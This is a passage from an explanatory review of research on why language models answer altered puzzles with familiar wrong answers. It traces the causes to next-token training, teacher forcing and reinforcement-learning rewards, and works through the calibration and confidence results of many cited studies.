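| 100 | 99.0% | 0.056 | 561 |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 0.305 | 3,351 |

The example shows that a model can have this fault and still achieve a low loss, but it doesn't show that training produces the fault. Keeping track of who is whose father helps predict text throughout a corpus, including in novels and court reports. A model that learned this skill elsewhere and applied it to the surgeon puzzle would get the ten exceptions right without having to learn them separately. A large model might also memorise them. Whether either happens depends on the network and the rest of the data, so we need experiments to find out.

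### Rare answers and rare tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, an early experimental study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that we should expect a system trained to predict internet text to do better when the task, the input or the correct output is common in such text. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where frequency shouldn't matter, and they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

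One task was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It correctly reversed the order of a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It translated into the usual form of Pig Latin (a children's word game that moves sounds to the end of words) with 42% accuracy, compared with 23% for a rare variant. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in a cipher and 11% of improbable ones.

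*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasoning behind the prediction about outputs as Bayesian. In that form it is

p(answer | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | answer) × p(answer)

For a cipher, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second factor makes no difference. But a model may compute the first factor only roughly. If its estimate from the letters favours the right answer by 1,000 to 1, but another sentence is 10,000 times as common in text, the model will favour the common sentence by 10 to 1. The same could happen with the surgeon puzzle, where the edit supports "father" but the familiar version supports "mother". On this account, a model can detect the edit and still get the answer wrong, as Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do.

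One published example looks like this kind of compromise. The correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Its first four words have the right lengths and the first letter is right, but the rest has little to do with the cipher text.

However, this isn't strictly a familiar-pattern error. The message used a shift of 12, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet. If GPT-4 had fallen back on the more common shift, its answer would have begun "Vdkk". In another example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the task was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6. The right answer is 490.2, and the familiar formula would have given 622.4. These examples show that accuracy drops on rare material, but not that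 a familiar answer replaces the correct one.

The study by McCoy and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of next-token training. GPT-4 had been through post-training as well, and the study compared prompts rather than checkpoints. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside because they conjectured that the much longer next-token stage shapes a model more. The best reason to attribute the effects to next-token training is that they predicted the effects from it before finding them.

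A year later, the same group tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did far better than earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On the original test sets, it scored about the same on common and rare versions of a task, possibly because both had become too easy. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, the rarer version of the task, than from the first, though its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%).

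The error rates in both studies are now out of date, but *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) provides some later support from a similar test. Models handled ciphers better when the message was real words rather than nonsense. GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first, second and third letters only with real words and a shift of 3, the shift that gives the Caesar cipher its name. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have memorised this case.

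### When the correct answer gives away the next step

In next-token training, a model learns to predict the fifth token of a solution from the first four tokens in the text, regardless of what it would have generated itself. This method, called *teacher forcing*, makes training fast because a model can learn from every position in a document at once. But it can also encourage shortcuts, because the earlier tokens of a solution may reveal the later ones.

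In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a task to expose this. Several paths, or arms, lead out from a central point, and each point is labelled with a random number. The prompt lists the links between points in random order, then gives the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them.

A small example with two arms has the links 4→66, 7→31, 31→52 and 7→4. The correct path from the start, 7, to the goal, 66, is 7, 4, 66. To choose 4 over 31, the model has to work backwards from 66. Once it has the 4, it can finish by looking up the link that begins with 4. On longer arms, each point after that first choice also takes one lookup, because teacher forcing always gives the model the correct previous point during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do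 arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's face.

They argue that the shortcut also makes the first point harder to learn. A model picks up the lookup rule quickly, and after that it learns nothing more from the later points. Only the first point still requires working backwards, and a single wrong step in that procedure makes the result no better than a guess.

The results fit this account. The researchers trained three models on 200,000 examples each: a small transformer starting from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three learned the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they completed about 1/d of the paths, the rate expected from picking one of the d arms at random. When the researchers put a random first point into the answer, the models followed that point's arm outwards nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led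 to the goal.

Average accuracy per token can be high even when a model fails to complete most paths. With five arms of four points each, a model that guesses the first point and looks up the rest gets 80% of tokens right when it is given the correct earlier points, but completes only 20% of paths on its own.

Two changes to training provide causal evidence. The first reversed the answers, so that the models wrote each path from the goal back to the centre. Finding each point then takes one lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The second replaced the answer's tokens with a meaningless placeholder during training. Most models then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples. The networks could evidently represent a solution that the usual next-token training didn't produce.

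Later work has reproduced the failure but not settled the explanation. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that models trained on next-token prediction performed at chance. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the Clever Hans account as a hypothesis, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) calls it an open question whether teacher forcing can learn the task. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), training a model to predict its internal states as well as tokens seemed to help, but the paper calls the result inconclusive.

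The first line of a worked solution often picks a method, and the following lines carry it out. Most of the tokens are in the following lines, so a model gets far more practice in continuing a method than in choosing one. That could produce a model that carries out the wrong method fluently, but this parallel with the path task is conjecture until someone tests it on ordinary solutions. Familiar puzzles also involve a different failure. In the path task, nothing on the surface hints at the right first step, whereas a famous puzzle is full of hints, and nearly all of them point to the usual answer. The model easily learns to predict the first step of the puzzle's solution, but from the wrong features.

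### Reading other people's text and continuing one's own

Teacher forcing also means that a model predicts each token from text someone else wrote during training, but from its own earlier output in use. This mismatch is usually called *exposure bias*, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how it can make errors cascade. If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake.

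The mismatch may also affect confidence. When a document states a fact the model didn't know, the statement is evidence about the world, because the writer probably had a reason for it. Training rewards the model for using this evidence, because doing so lowers the loss on the rest of the document. A sentence the model has just generated contains no such evidence, but the model processes it the same way.

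Suppose a model gives "mother" a probability of 60% and "father" 40% on some version of the surgeon puzzle, and samples "mother". In the documents it learned from, perhaps 95% of the writers who stated an answer were right, and hardly any retracted it in the next sentence. The most probable continuation is therefore a confident explanation, and the model writes one even though it gave its answer a probability of only 60%. Post-training that makes a model write like an expert could strengthen this effect, since experts are usually right and rarely change their minds halfway through a paragraph.

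This argument is based on how training works, and the experiments in this section don't test it. A researcher could test it by comparing the explanations that follow answers a model gave with 60% and with 99% probability. If the explanations are equally confident in both cases, that would support the argument. Reinforcement learning may be able to change the habit, because it scores text the model generated and can therefore reward the model for identifying its own mistakes.

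### Sentence patterns as cues

The studies so far don't show that next-token training attaches an answer to a superficial feature of a question, but *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It examines grammatical patterns, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern "adverb, verb, proper noun, verb". If questions about countries often have this pattern, a model might come to associate the pattern with countries.

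The team took facts from Wikipedia that link a subject to an object, such as Paris to France. They covered 17 kinds of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague so that it didn't reveal the topic. For countries, they wrote that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the object, without any mention of geography. They used 21,606 such examples to further train three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models already trained on 3 trillion tokens.

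They then asked the models to complete the facts in sentences with altered wording. They replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the sentence in a new pattern. They also put facts into sentences that belonged to another topic, for example a country into the sentence for genres. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, gave the expected answer this often:

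| Wording | Sentence from the same topic | Sentence from another topic |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model completed 94% of the facts in the familiar sentences, so it had learned them. That rate fell by more than half when the facts were put in another topic's sentence. Within a topic, using antonyms made no difference, so the model can't have relied much on the sentence's meaning. Results were similar for the smaller models and for versions without post-training.

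Words still mattered. In the controlled experiment, the row for random words shows accuracy falling to between 13% and 24% across the three models. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more on the antonym sentences, but these are odd rather than meaningless. Zewe's account of the study for MIT News, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, nevertheless reports that models often answered correctly "even when the question was complete nonsense". The paper does include a case like this, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

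The design also makes the reliance on sentence patterns less surprising. The wording was so vague that, apart from the subject, the sentence pattern was almost the only sign of which fact to give. If the pattern for genres has always had a genre as its answer, a model that doesn't answer "France" when it sees Paris there has learned its training data well. So the experiment shows that next-token training can tie answers to the form of a sentence when the data offer little else. It doesn't show what happens when meaning is also available and form is merely easier to use. The experiment also used a short round of further training on a finished model, with the same loss as the first stage but far narrower data than a pretraining corpus.

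Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they hadn't trained themselves, using prompts from a collection called FlanV2. They counted a prompt as "in-domain" for a given example if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as "cross-domain" if it hadn't. On a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights got 85% right with in-domain prompts reworded with synonyms and 48% with reworded cross-domain ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick got 33% with both. These gaps are hard to interpret because prompts that failed once will tend to fail again when reworded, whatever the reason. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2.

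### Why base models tend to be well calibrated

Base models aren't badly overconfident on ordinary questions, though we might expect them to be if next-token training leaves models with shortcuts and misplaced certainty. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using a version of the agreement measure from the previous section. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one.

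Their explanation starts from the loss. Suppose that on all the questions where a model is 70% confident, it is right 60% of the time. It could improve by shifting some probability away from its favourite answer whenever it is 70% confident. At 70%, the part of the loss that depends on this choice is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

and at 60% it is 0.673. If the model can easily learn such a correction, training should already have found it.

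Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let c be the model's confidence in its most likely answer to a question. A correction multiplies the probability of every response that means the same as that answer by e^τ(c) and rescales the rest, where τ is any function with values between −1 and 1. The model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no choice of τ lowers its average loss on those questions. Applying this to real models is less certain, because it relies on the assumption that training finds every correction that is easy to learn, which the researchers support with partial results.

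The corrections should be easy to learn when a model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. This is possible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation the model hasn't done yet. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but it doesn't make that prediction for models that reason first or are trained on rewards.

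More than 650 evaluations confirmed this, covering several model families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy justified.

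Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison of Mistral 7B versions, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while a version further trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. We would expect this if the form of the loss affects calibration, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO also introduced new data.

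The example of the ten exceptions is consistent with this. The correction τ(c) depends only on the model's confidence. The model that ignored the edit had the same confidence, 99.9%, in all 10,010 cases, so any correction would change its confidence on the usual and the altered puzzles together and would gain nothing. Under the theorem, that model is perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong on every altered puzzle.

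Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar limit. Their theory covers questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text, so they wouldn't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions. Altered twins are an even clearer exception, since researchers write them precisely because the corpus contains so few. OpenAI's analysis of hallucination, covered in the next section, also builds on the link between this loss and calibration.

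### What to expect from a base model

If next-token training is the main cause of a familiar-pattern error, the base model should already make it. Its confidence should be close to its accuracy on the original puzzles and other ordinary questions. On the altered twins, its confidence should be almost as high, but its accuracy should be much lower. A researcher with an open base model could check this by sampling 50 direct answers to each riddle and each twin at a temperature of 1. The prompt should include a few solved examples, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, so that the base model answers the question. Those examples shouldn't all be trick questions, because they would lead the model to expect a trick, which is the expectation the test is meant to measure.

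Post-training is the likely source if a chat model is overconfident on familiar questions as well and its base model isn't. It is also the likely source if the base model splits 60 to 40 on a twin where the chat model always answers "mother".

Next-token training is also a poor explanation for the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the altered riddles, because both models presumably began with this kind of training on a lot of similar text. Their corpora may differ in ways that matter, such as in how many altered puzzles they contain, but the developers' later training is at least as plausible a cause. No one outside the two companies can tell which it was without the base models.

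## How rewards for correct or pleasing answers raise confidence

Next-token training keeps a base model's confidence close to its accuracy on ordinary questions because the loss rises when the two differ. Reinforcement learning instead uses a reward, usually for answers that a checker accepts or that people like, and these rewards don't penalize the model for being more confident than it is accurate.

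### A 60% belief under a reward of 1 or 0

Suppose a model meets many questions of a kind where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%, and it can't tell which are which. It answers A with probability p. RLVR gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is

R = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

If the model samples answers in proportion to the probability it assigns to each being correct, its probability p of answering A is 0.6 and its average reward is 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.60. The average reward rises linearly with p, so training keeps raising p until the model always answers A.

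A researcher who measures confidence by agreement between samples would then record 100% confidence on questions where the model is right 60% of the time. Before this training, the model's most common answer had 60% agreement and 60% accuracy, which is perfect calibration. But the training also raises the accuracy of a single answer from 52% to 60%.

Next-token training on the same questions would have stopped at 60%, because its loss penalises confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones, whereas the reward gives both 0.

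In practice, training may stop well short of certainty. The push on the score behind p is proportional to p(1 − p), so it weakens as p approaches 1. Many developers also keep the penalty for drifting from the original model. With that penalty, the best the model can do is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale. The odds of A over B, which began at 1.5 to 1, become

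1.5 × e^(0.2/β)

With β = 0.1 that is about 11 to 1, or 92% confidence. With β = 0.001, it is as good as certain.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same push towards a single answer, but its measurements suggest that the push is incomplete. The researchers used a right-or-wrong reward to train Qwen3-8B to diagnose patients from short descriptions, then sampled three diagnoses for each patient. On average, 62% of a patient's diagnoses were distinct, compared with 33% if all three had agreed. The paper's table has no matching figure for the model before training, so we can't tell how much the training narrowed its answers.

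The reward in this argument depends only on the answer, not on any confidence percentage the model states. A model could therefore give the same answer every time and still report 60% confidence, if something else in its training had taught it to.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

A right-or-wrong reward also discourages a model from saying that it doesn't know. Abstaining earns 0, while a guess with probability c of being right earns c on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns more than abstaining, at 1/365 on average.

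*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in the second half of its argument about where plausible falsehoods come from. In the first half, it argues that a base model that fits its corpus well would still generate some false statements, even if the corpus contained none.

Their proof compares generating statements with the simpler task of telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the corpus and half are picked at random from a large set of plausible errors. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors. We count the model as judging a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

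rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model and the corpus give to statements above the threshold.

The model can misclassify statements in two ways, and both lead it to generate errors. First, it can mistake an error for a valid statement. Each error in the set makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates a misclassified error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Second, the model can give valid statements too little probability. If it is calibrated, it must still put as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the corpus does. When errors far outnumber valid statements, most of that probability has to fall on errors.

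Birthdays are the standard example, because each person has 364 wrong dates and the text usually contains no hint of the right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In this account, other errors, such as miscounting letters, can occur because the model is badly suited to the task.

This explains errors but not overconfidence, because a calibrated model that hasn't learned a birthday would spread its probability over many dates. The paper's opening example looks like this. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. By the agreement measure, it had little confidence in any of them, so its failure was answering instead of abstaining.

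Kalai and colleagues then try to explain why post-training leaves this habit in place. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes models to score well on them will therefore favour a model that guesses over an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model under two grading schemes to see whether the guessing changes.

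Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A model with confidence c then expects

c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

points from answering. At 60% confidence that is −0.6, so it should abstain, and at 80% it is 0.2, so it should answer.

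If developers used this rule as a training reward, it would teach a model when to answer, but it would still push the model towards a single answer. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to A and 20% to B, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. Always answering A earns 0.2 points on average, while sampling answers in proportion to those probabilities earns −0.28, because B is usually wrong. Without the deduction, the two strategies earn 0.80 and 0.68. The penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to answer A every time, and the model's repeated answers would still agree 100% of the time with only 80% accuracy.

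### Reward models that prefer high confidence scores

RLHF can raise confidence in a different way, because its reward comes from a model of what people prefer. If that reward model scores confident-sounding responses higher, the language model will learn to express more confidence, whether or not its answers are right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model prefers responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to the same response, and compared the rewards. The reward model consistently favoured the higher number, on both the better and the worse responses. A model trained with DPO, which can be used to score responses in the same way, had the same preference.

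The test expressed confidence only as numbers, though people often cite this result as showing that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. The prompt described the number as confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness", so the reward model may have treated it partly as a quality rating. The test did not measure whether the model would also score "the surgeon is his mother" above "the surgeon is probably his mother".

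The same formula gives the effect on training. If stating a high number adds Δ to the reward regardless of the answer, the best policy multiplies the odds of stating a high number rather than a low one by e^(Δ/β), whether or not the answer is correct.

Leng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured *expected calibration error* (ECE) by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

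In plain PPO training, no prompt asked for a confidence score. The paper describes calibration as getting worse, but for this model expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the supervised model it started from. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score, and the same reward model graded the response and score together. ECE in this version was higher than under plain PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons.

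On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, all three versions of the model had an accuracy between 41% and 47% when answering directly. Assuming the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence can be calculated from the published figures as about 87% before reinforcement learning, 89% after plain PPO and 99% after PPO with scores.

Leng and colleagues then adjusted the reward model to favor high confidence scores only on the better responses and low scores on the worse ones, and repeated the training with the same prompts. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE was 0.12 instead of 0.22, and accuracy was 77% in both runs. Because the runs differed only in the reward model, this is good evidence that the original reward model's bias toward high scores had raised the trained model's stated confidence. Asking for scores during training had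 a smaller and less consistent effect on Mistral 7B, which the team trained with a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point.

### Three kinds of training on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All three used questions from the same seven tests and ran for 1,600 training steps. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

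For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was taken from the probability of the option it chose. For open questions, the model answered and was then asked "Is this answer correct?", and the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were compared. The training data also included questions of this kind.

Besides ECE, they reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

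| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

On average, GRPO slightly lowered ECE and barely changed AUROC, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it "degraded confidence reliability". The abstract says the same of DPO, which did lower AUROC but also lowered ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more informative. The starting model had already been through GRPO as the last step of its original training, so the comparison shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning had damaged it.

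The results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, support the 60/40 argument better when broken down by confidence. The team sorted the answers into ten equal groups, by how confident the model was. After GRPO, the model gave "Yes" a probability of about 1% in the fifth group, although 44% of those answers were right. The probability rose to 96% in the sixth group, where 67% were right, and to almost 100% in the groups above that.

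A right-or-wrong reward favours a sharp jump from low confidence to high. If an answer has a 44% chance of being right, the model earns the most reward by always saying "No", and at 67% by always saying "Yes". Supervised fine-tuning on the same judgements instead gave 46% confidence where 44% of answers were right, and 64% where 64% were right. The starting model also jumped sharply, but at a much lower accuracy, already giving "Yes" a probability of 98% in a group where only 34% of answers were right. GRPO therefore moved an existing jump to around 50% accuracy, where a right-or-wrong reward would put it.

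The DPO result is harder to interpret because, for the trivia and mathematics questions, the rejected response in each pair was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model to prefer an answer over an empty response, but didn't teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Base models provide a cleaner baseline. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found higher ECE in all six post-trained models it tested than in their base versions, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of later training. A later section covers such comparisons in detail.

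They also showed the post-trained models an answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The rewards described so far don't directly predict this difference, but it fits the earlier suggestion that a model treats an answer it has just given as better evidence than it is. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the difference.

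### When reinforcement learning leaves calibration intact

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The model output a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model's probability matches how often the outcome occurs.

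Accuracy on new experiments was 67% with both PPO and GRPO, but expected calibration error was 0.04 with PPO and 0.29 with GRPO. The two methods turn rewards into updates differently, and the team traced GRPO's higher calibration error to the step where it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

We can see why this matters with an outcome that occurs 80% of the time and a model whose predictions cluster around 80%. A small increase in the prediction raises the reward at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the outcome occurs, and lowers it at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5 if it doesn't. The average push is

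0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0

so the prediction stays where it should. But the rewards within a group are also four times as spread out when the outcome doesn't occur. Dividing by that spread makes both rates equal, and the push becomes proportional to 0.8 − 0.2, which is positive. The model learns to predict more than 80%. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove predictions to 99% for every outcome more likely than not and to 1% for the rest. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division and trained Qwen3-4B again, ECE fell to 0.04.

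This is strong evidence about GRPO, because the overconfidence disappeared when the team changed one step. The reward here scored the stated probability itself, so the result doesn't contradict the 60/40 argument. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that rewarding correct answers causes overconfidence, although *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites it for that claim. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) do report worse calibration after training on correctness, mainly in mathematics and code.

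The reward also affects whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of rewards that took stated confidence into account, some designed to favour overconfidence and others underconfidence. The trained models tended to err in the direction their reward favoured. A later section on attempted fixes covers rewards designed to produce good calibration, such as RLCR.

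Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and the reasoning itself can also affect calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than models that don't reason, and that their calibration improved as the reasoning went on. To separate reasoning from training, the researchers gave ordinary models three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning in the prompt. This improved calibration without changing the models' weights. A reasoning model may therefore be well calibrated because of what it writes before answering, even if the reward encouraged overconfidence.

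More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. This doesn't directly contradict the other result, which came from questions with right answers that a model could try to recall and check. The climate task instead asked models to match the experts' level of doubt. Giving a model some time to reason is also a different change from extending that time.

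### What this implies for altered problems

None of these studies appears to have tested altered twins. Most used standard questions in mathematics, code, trivia or common sense. TruthfulQA comes closest because its questions invite a familiar wrong answer, but they aren't edited versions of problems with a known right answer. Kalai and colleagues mention asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as an example of a prompt that may differ from the training data, but they didn't test it. It is also a well-known trick question in its original form. Its altered twin would compare a pound of feathers with two pounds of lead.

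By the 60/40 argument, if a model treats originals and twins alike and its training questions contain many more originals, a right-or-wrong reward should still push it towards the usual answer on both. That would make little difference to the base model in the earlier example, which already gave "mother" a probability of 99.9%. It would matter much more for a model that gave the wrong answer to the twin a probability of only 60%, because training could raise that to near-certainty while improving the model's score on the originals.

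## Whether reinforcement learning rewards recognised templates

If the usual solution is right on nearly every training question, a model that recalls it earns almost the same average reward from a right-or-wrong checker as one that reads each question carefully. Training then acts on the small difference in reward, which can favour either approach.

### Template and careful reading as two actions

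Suppose a model can answer a recognisable kind of question either by applying the template or by reading the question carefully and working out the answer. We can treat the choice as a single action a, with probability π₀(a) before reinforcement learning and π(a) after it. Let r(a) be the share of training prompts on which that approach earns the reward.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives the objective of RLVR as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF:

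J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

As the previous section noted, the best a model can do under this penalty is to multiply each original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale. To see why, write that solution as

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(a) and substituting it into J gives

J = β log Z − β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π*(a)]

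The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is never negative, by the same inequality used to show why next-token training matches corpus frequencies. The sum is zero only when π = π*, so J is highest there.

Here is an invented example. Before reinforcement learning, the model uses the template 95% of the time and reads carefully 5% of the time. The template gives the right answer on 95% of training prompts and careful reading on 99%. The odds of the template over careful reading start at 19 to 1 and become

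19 × e^(−0.04/β)

| | Template | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 5% |
| β = 0.1 | 93% | 7% |
| β = 0.01 | 26% | 74% |
| β = 0.001 | about 0% | about 100% |

If the penalty on drift is weak, the model comes to rely mostly on careful reading, which is the better approach. A strong penalty prevents almost all of this shift, because careful reading's advantage of four percentage points is too small to offset the penalty for much drift.

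All of that advantage comes from the 5% of training prompts that the template doesn't fit. Without them, the template is right every time. If careful reading is also right every time, the odds stay at 19 to 1 for any β. If careful reading still slips on 1% of prompts, training favours the template, which rises to 98% at β = 0.01. For careful reading to reach even odds, the share of prompts that the template doesn't fit has to be about

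0.01 + 2.94β

or 30% of the training prompts at β = 0.1, 4% at β = 0.01 and 1.3% at β = 0.001.

The example assumes that the model picks an approach before it notices whether the template fits. If it notices first, it can choose separately for prompts where the template fits and prompts where it fails. Where the template fails, careful reading gets a reward of 0.99 and the template gets 0, so even at β = 0.1 the odds shift towards careful reading by a factor of about 20,000. Reinforcement learning should therefore quickly remove errors on edits that the model notices before choosing, if the training questions include some. It is harder to remove errors on edits that the model notices only after starting the familiar solution.

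### One format takes over

The formula also predicts that one approach should crowd out the others when the penalty is weak. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in models whose training data the researchers controlled completely. They trained transformers with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch on mathematical text and on worked solutions in up to three formats: short Python functions (TinyGSM), code between special markers (OpenMathInstruct1) and ordinary prose (OpenMathInstruct2). They could therefore count how often a model used each format during reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset.

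A 150-million-weight model that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within its first pass through the questions, when its accuracy also rose fastest. By the end of training, its most common answer out of 64 was right more often than before, but its pass@64, the share of problems on which at least one of 64 sampled answers is right, had fallen slightly. The model had therefore lost some solutions it used to find occasionally. When the team raised β from 0.001 to 0.01, the model kept some prose solutions, its pass@64 held steady, and its final accuracy was about the same.

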